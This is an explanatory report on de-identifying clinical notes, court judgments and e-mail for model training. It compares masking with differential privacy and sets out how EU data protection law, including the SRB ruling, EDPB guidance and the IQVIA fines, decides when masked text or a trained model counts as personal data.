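Differential privacy in training protects only against leakage from the model. Anyone who reads the notes still sees them unchanged. Another method adds noise to the text itself by replacing each word with a randomly chosen similar one. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with masking on 102 intensive care notes.

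They then trained models on the treated notes to recognise drugs and disorders, and to detect whether a drug had caused a disorder. The table shows F1 scores, with the best result for each method that used noise.

| Treatment | Drugs and disorders | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Masking by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Masking by a tagger | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Noise only | 0.48 | 0.32 |
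| Tagger, then noise | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Language model, then noise | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Noise roughly halved the scores, because a sentence about a side effect stops making sense when its words change at random. All the best noise results used ε = 512 or more, where the formal privacy guarantee is meaningless. With much more noise, too few intact examples of side effects remained to train a model.

Masking alone left many identifiers in the notes. Even GPT-4o, which leaked the least of the five language models, missed 310 of 879. Only masking with a language model and then adding noise kept leakage below 10%, and Miranda and colleagues recommend this combination for sharing notes. Judging by their own scores, though, a hospital that used it would lose much of what makes the notes worth sharing. The collection was small and the researchers didn't train the maskers on Dutch notes, so a hospital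 should probably try a locally adapted masker before adding noise.

### Which defences suit which text

The choice between scrubbing and differential privacy depends on where the identifiers appear, whether the data holder has a list to check them against, and whether the holder can group each person's records into a single unit for differential privacy.

| | Judgments | Health records | E-mail |
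|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Throughout a life story | Often in expected places, plus local terms | Anywhere, often without a cue |
| List to check against | Parties in the court's register | Patient database | Staff directory, which leaves out outsiders |
| Natural unit | All rulings in one dispute | All notes on one patient | None that covers people who are only mentioned |

Scrubbing and differential privacy work best on health records. A hospital can search for each patient's known details, describe its local terms to a language model, replace identifiers with surrogates and shift the dates. It can also use record numbers to group each patient's notes, then train with differential privacy for each patient instead of each note. These steps don't remove details such as a twin sister or night shifts, so the notes should stay in the kind of secure environment that Ford and colleagues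 describe.

A court that publishes its rulings can't restrict who reads them, so it depends more on masking. It needs a detector tested on the same type of case, surrogates or neutral labels instead of initials, and a separate check for facts that the press may have reported. Differential privacy doesn't protect the published ruling, but it is useful to a company that trains a model on unmasked judgments. The company should group all the rulings in a dispute so that a person who appears in several doesn't lose protection.

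E-mail is the hardest case because thorough masking destroys much of the ordinary language that makes it valuable, and neither a message nor a mailbox is the right unit of differential privacy for someone like Ilse. A hospital can first delete quoted replies and signatures, which removes many repeated identifiers without touching what people wrote, then scrub the rest and train with differential privacy for each mailbox. Because these steps may miss details about bystanders, the hospital should also test the model for leaks and limit its use to staff who could already read the mail. If the hospital wants to offer the public a drafting assistant, it would do better to train it on other text.

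## When masked text or a trained model is still personal data in law

A hospital that removes identifying details from its staff e-mail before training still needs to know whether data protection law applies to the result. The GDPR covers personal data but not anonymous data. A company that receives truly anonymous patient notes can therefore keep them, sell them or train on them without telling the patients or finding a legal basis under the GDPR.

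### Means reasonably likely to be used

Text is personal data if it relates to a living person whom someone could identify by means reasonably likely to be used. According to the EDPB's draft guidelines, the EU's highest court has defined this phrase mainly by excluding methods that are very unlikely to identify the person in practice because they can't work, are against the law, or take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. Almost any other method can count, from reading the document to hiring a specialist.

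The EDPB accepts a contract that forbids re-identification only as a supplement to technical safeguards. Such a contract is not the same as a legal ban, and even a legal ban offers little assurance if there is evidence that people ignore it. The EDPB also warns against arguing that nobody would want to identify the people in the data, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.

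The EDPB expects AI agents to cut the cost of gathering and combining public information, as the experiments on interviews have already shown. A text that was anonymous when a court released it can therefore become personal data later, and whoever holds it at that point has to comply with the GDPR.

### One text, two answers

Suppose the hospital that treated Ilse Tarrowby sends her masked discharge summary to a company and keeps the original. The hospital can still identify her, but the company may not be able to. The question is whether the same text can be personal data for the hospital but not for the company.

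The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in September 2025 on when pseudonymised text is still personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It gave some of the pseudonymised comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the writers that Deloitte might receive their comments.

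In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for every person. If pseudonymisation really prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal data for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data, because this duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the SRB could identify them then. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

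They also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. E-mail is full of such opinions. Odo Pennimarsh's remark that he can't run the unit one short relates to him, so it is personal data if someone could identify him.

The EDPB describes two limits on how far a recipient can rely on the ruling. A company that handles text on a hospital's instructions must treat it as personal data if the hospital can identify the patients. If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the text on to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the text is indirectly personal data for the recipient too. A research institute that decides for itself how to use the text can judge whether the text is personal data by whether the institute itself can identify the patients, but the second limit still applies.

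### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not have been personal data for a holder who could not identify anyone from it, even if a later recipient could. This would have spared companies from working out what later recipients might know, but it would have removed the EDPB's limit on passing data on.

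The existing definition of personal data still applies, and the member states want to keep it, as White reported in October 2026. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises an essay from the same month by Korff, an emeritus professor of international law. Korff welcomes the withdrawal of the proposed change to the definition, but warns that attempts to revive it continue and that the change would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU.

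### Three criteria for anonymous data

The EDPB adopted Guidelines 02/2026 as a draft on 7 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October, so the final version may differ. The table applies the draft's three criteria to Ilse's judgment with her name masked.

| Criterion | Data meets it if | Ilse's masked judgment |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of details relates to one person | Fails, because nobody else has the same history |
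| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record to other data about the same person | Fails if a newspaper covered the pay dispute |
| No Inference | Nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about one person | Fails, because a colleague could learn her diagnosis |

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, the holder has to examine whether the failure allows someone to identify a person. The EDPB's examples mostly concern tables, location records and statistics, so applying the criteria to free text takes some interpretation. Almost any detailed life story is unique and will fail the first criterion, so this further examination will usually decide whether such text is anonymous.

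A low average success rate for attackers does not make a collection anonymous. If an attack can reliably identify one person, the whole collection counts as personal data unless the holder treats that person's records separately. But an attack that is only occasionally right does not count if the attacker can't tell when it is right. The simulated attack by Jiang and colleagues ended in a random guess, so it would probably not be enough by itself to make the collection personal data, but it would be enough if a colleague recognised Ilse with confidence.

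### The IQVIA decision

On 23 September 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined IQVIA Solutions Italy €7 million over a database the company had described as anonymous. According to the EDPB's summary of the decision, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the database held health information on about one million patients of 800 general practitioners. Drug companies and others commissioned studies based on it.

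Each patient had a code that stayed the same over time and linked their diagnoses, prescriptions, examinations and vaccinations to their year of birth, sex and location. The Garante found that this made it possible to single patients out and potentially re-identify them by reasonable means.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the location data pointed to one of the 800 practices, patients were spread evenly among them, and birth years were spread evenly over 80 years. The average number of patients who share a sex, birth year and practice would be

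1,000,000 ÷ (2 × 80 × 800) ≈ 8

One or two diagnoses or prescriptions would usually be enough to tell these eight people apart.

IQVIA commissioned risk assessments from a company in its own group. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that one of them used k-anonymity and gave a final risk value of 3, which IQVIA considered low. The Garante replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes, so a patient who shares those with others may be unique once the rest are included. It also rejected the argument that the codes were meaningless strings, since an unreadable code still links one person's records.

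Doctors had typed identifying details into the free-text fields. According to Hennis, the software that extracted the records did not remove these details, and IQVIA had not checked its output. The database held direct identifiers, including names, tax codes and addresses, for about 3,370 patients, and health data for about 3,080 of them. Only about one patient in 300 was affected, but those records were personal data on any view of the law.

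IQVIA also relied on the SRB ruling. Hennis explains that the Garante did not treat IQVIA as a mere recipient, because IQVIA had chosen and paid for the extraction software, owned the database and used it for its own business. A company that designs the data collection is therefore in a weaker position to rely on the ruling than an institute that receives a finished file.

The Garante gave IQVIA 120 days to comply with the GDPR if it wants to continue. Otherwise, the doctors must anonymise the records themselves, under safeguards the Garante specified. In Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026), the company reserved the right to appeal.

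The French regulator, CNIL, had reached a similar result in May, when it fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million over two databases, one of them supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies (*Health data*, 2026). IQVIA cited the SRB ruling there too, according to Ravia and Hammer's *CNIL Fines IQVIA EUR 5 Million Over Health Data* (2026). Neither case concerned a language model, but both suggest that regulators will read the ruling narrowly when a company holds long, detailed histories of individual patients.

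### When a trained model is anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB does not assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the chance that users obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. National regulators decide this case by case. Euronews (2024) quotes Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of the digital rights group EDRi, who warned that this broad discretion could lead to inconsistent enforcement.

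Under the 2026 draft, a model fails the No Inference criterion if someone can prompt it with facts about a person and obtain new, meaningful information that depends on that person's data. If nobody can trace how the model produced the information, the EDPB suggests comparing the model with a version trained without the person's records. Researchers use the same comparison to separate memorisation from guessing. If an inference about Ilse works equally well with both versions, it does not come from her data.

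If an insurer's model predicts HIV from a customer's blood count, the prediction doesn't make the model personal data as long as the model would predict the same without that customer's record in its training data. But the prediction itself is personal data because it concerns an identified customer, so the GDPR limits what the insurer may do with it.

By these standards, many of the unprotected models in the leakage experiments would probably not be anonymous. GPT-2 Large, for instance, produced full names from real court cases. Scrubbing and differential privacy strengthen the argument that a model is anonymous, but a developer would still have to test the model. Access also matters, because an attacker can try far more methods on a downloaded model than on one that only hospital staff can query.

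According to LexisNexis, another main theme of the opinion is how unlawful training affects a model's later use. A regulator can order a developer to delete unlawfully used data or even the model. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, even if the training broke the law. The GDPR still covers any new personal data that users enter.

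### A fixed list or a test of circumstances

Apart from its condition about actual knowledge, HIPAA's Safe Harbor applies the same way to every recipient. A hospital can check for the listed identifiers without investigating who might read the notes. The European test takes more work, and experts may disagree about the result, which may also change over time.

In return, the European test covers details that no list contains, such as Ilse's twin sister. The Safe Harbor list also omits much of what exposed IQVIA's patients, including their sex, year of birth, diagnoses and prescriptions. The EDPB offers a simpler method for holders who don't want to assess each recipient separately. They can treat the text as personal data if identification is possible at all, though this may lead them to protect some text that is legally anonymous.

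### The nurse's three documents

The masked judgment is probably personal data for the court, which has the original, and for readers, who may include Ilse's colleagues and local journalists. The EDPB cites a case where the Court of Justice assessed a press release from the perspective of investigative journalists, because they were among its intended readers. A company that downloads the judgment for training may not know Ilse, but it could search for reports of the pay dispute. A model that repeats the passage could also show it to people who know her.

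Ilse's discharge summary is personal data for the hospital that treated her. After masking, it might be anonymous for an independent institute with strict security. In an EDPB example, such an institute could disregard patients' friends and relatives because they were extremely unlikely to receive the data, even after a leak. But if the court had published the judgment in her case with her name and the institute could find it with a web search, the summary would be personal data for the institute too.

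The e-mail thread is personal data for St Aldwin's, which has the original and employs people who would recognise everyone in it. An outside developer might be unable to identify anyone once the names and addresses are masked, but would still have to treat the thread as personal data if it worked on the hospital's instructions. The same would apply to an independent developer that sold the finished drafting assistant back to St Aldwin's, because Karin Wexcombe might recognise Ilse in a sentence the model reproduced.

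### Whether publication permits training

A court publishes judgments under its own legal powers, but a company that trains a model on them is using the personal data for a different purpose and needs its own legal basis. Lawful publication does not in itself give the company permission, though how much it helps the company is disputed.

Those in favour can argue that courts publish judgments so that people can study the law, and that a legal research model serves the same purpose. The company could rely on its legitimate interests, which Opinion 28/2024 accepts as a possible basis for training. It would have to show that it needs the data and that the interests of the people in the judgments do not outweigh its own. The public availability of the judgments can help the company's case because it affects how those people might reasonably expect their data to be used.

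Opponents can reply that Ilse went to court to get her job back, not to supply training data. Using health data also requires a specific exemption. One exemption covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but it fits Ilse's case poorly because the court published her diagnosis. Lawgent reports that Korff criticises exceptions in the EU's AI Act for weakening the limits on reusing data and the protection of sensitive data. The Italian regulator's *Nota informativa in materia di web scraping* (Garante Privacy, 2024) suggests ways to protect personal data on websites from collection for AI training, so the regulator evidently doesn't regard everything online as free to use.

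The courts have not settled the matter. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. According to a notice on Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Court of Rome upheld an appeal against the decision in March 2026.

The necessity requirement gives developers a good reason to mask names even in public judgments. A model can learn how judges reason about dismissal without learning the name of the dismissed employee. If lawyers need to find a case by name, the tool can look it up in the court's database.
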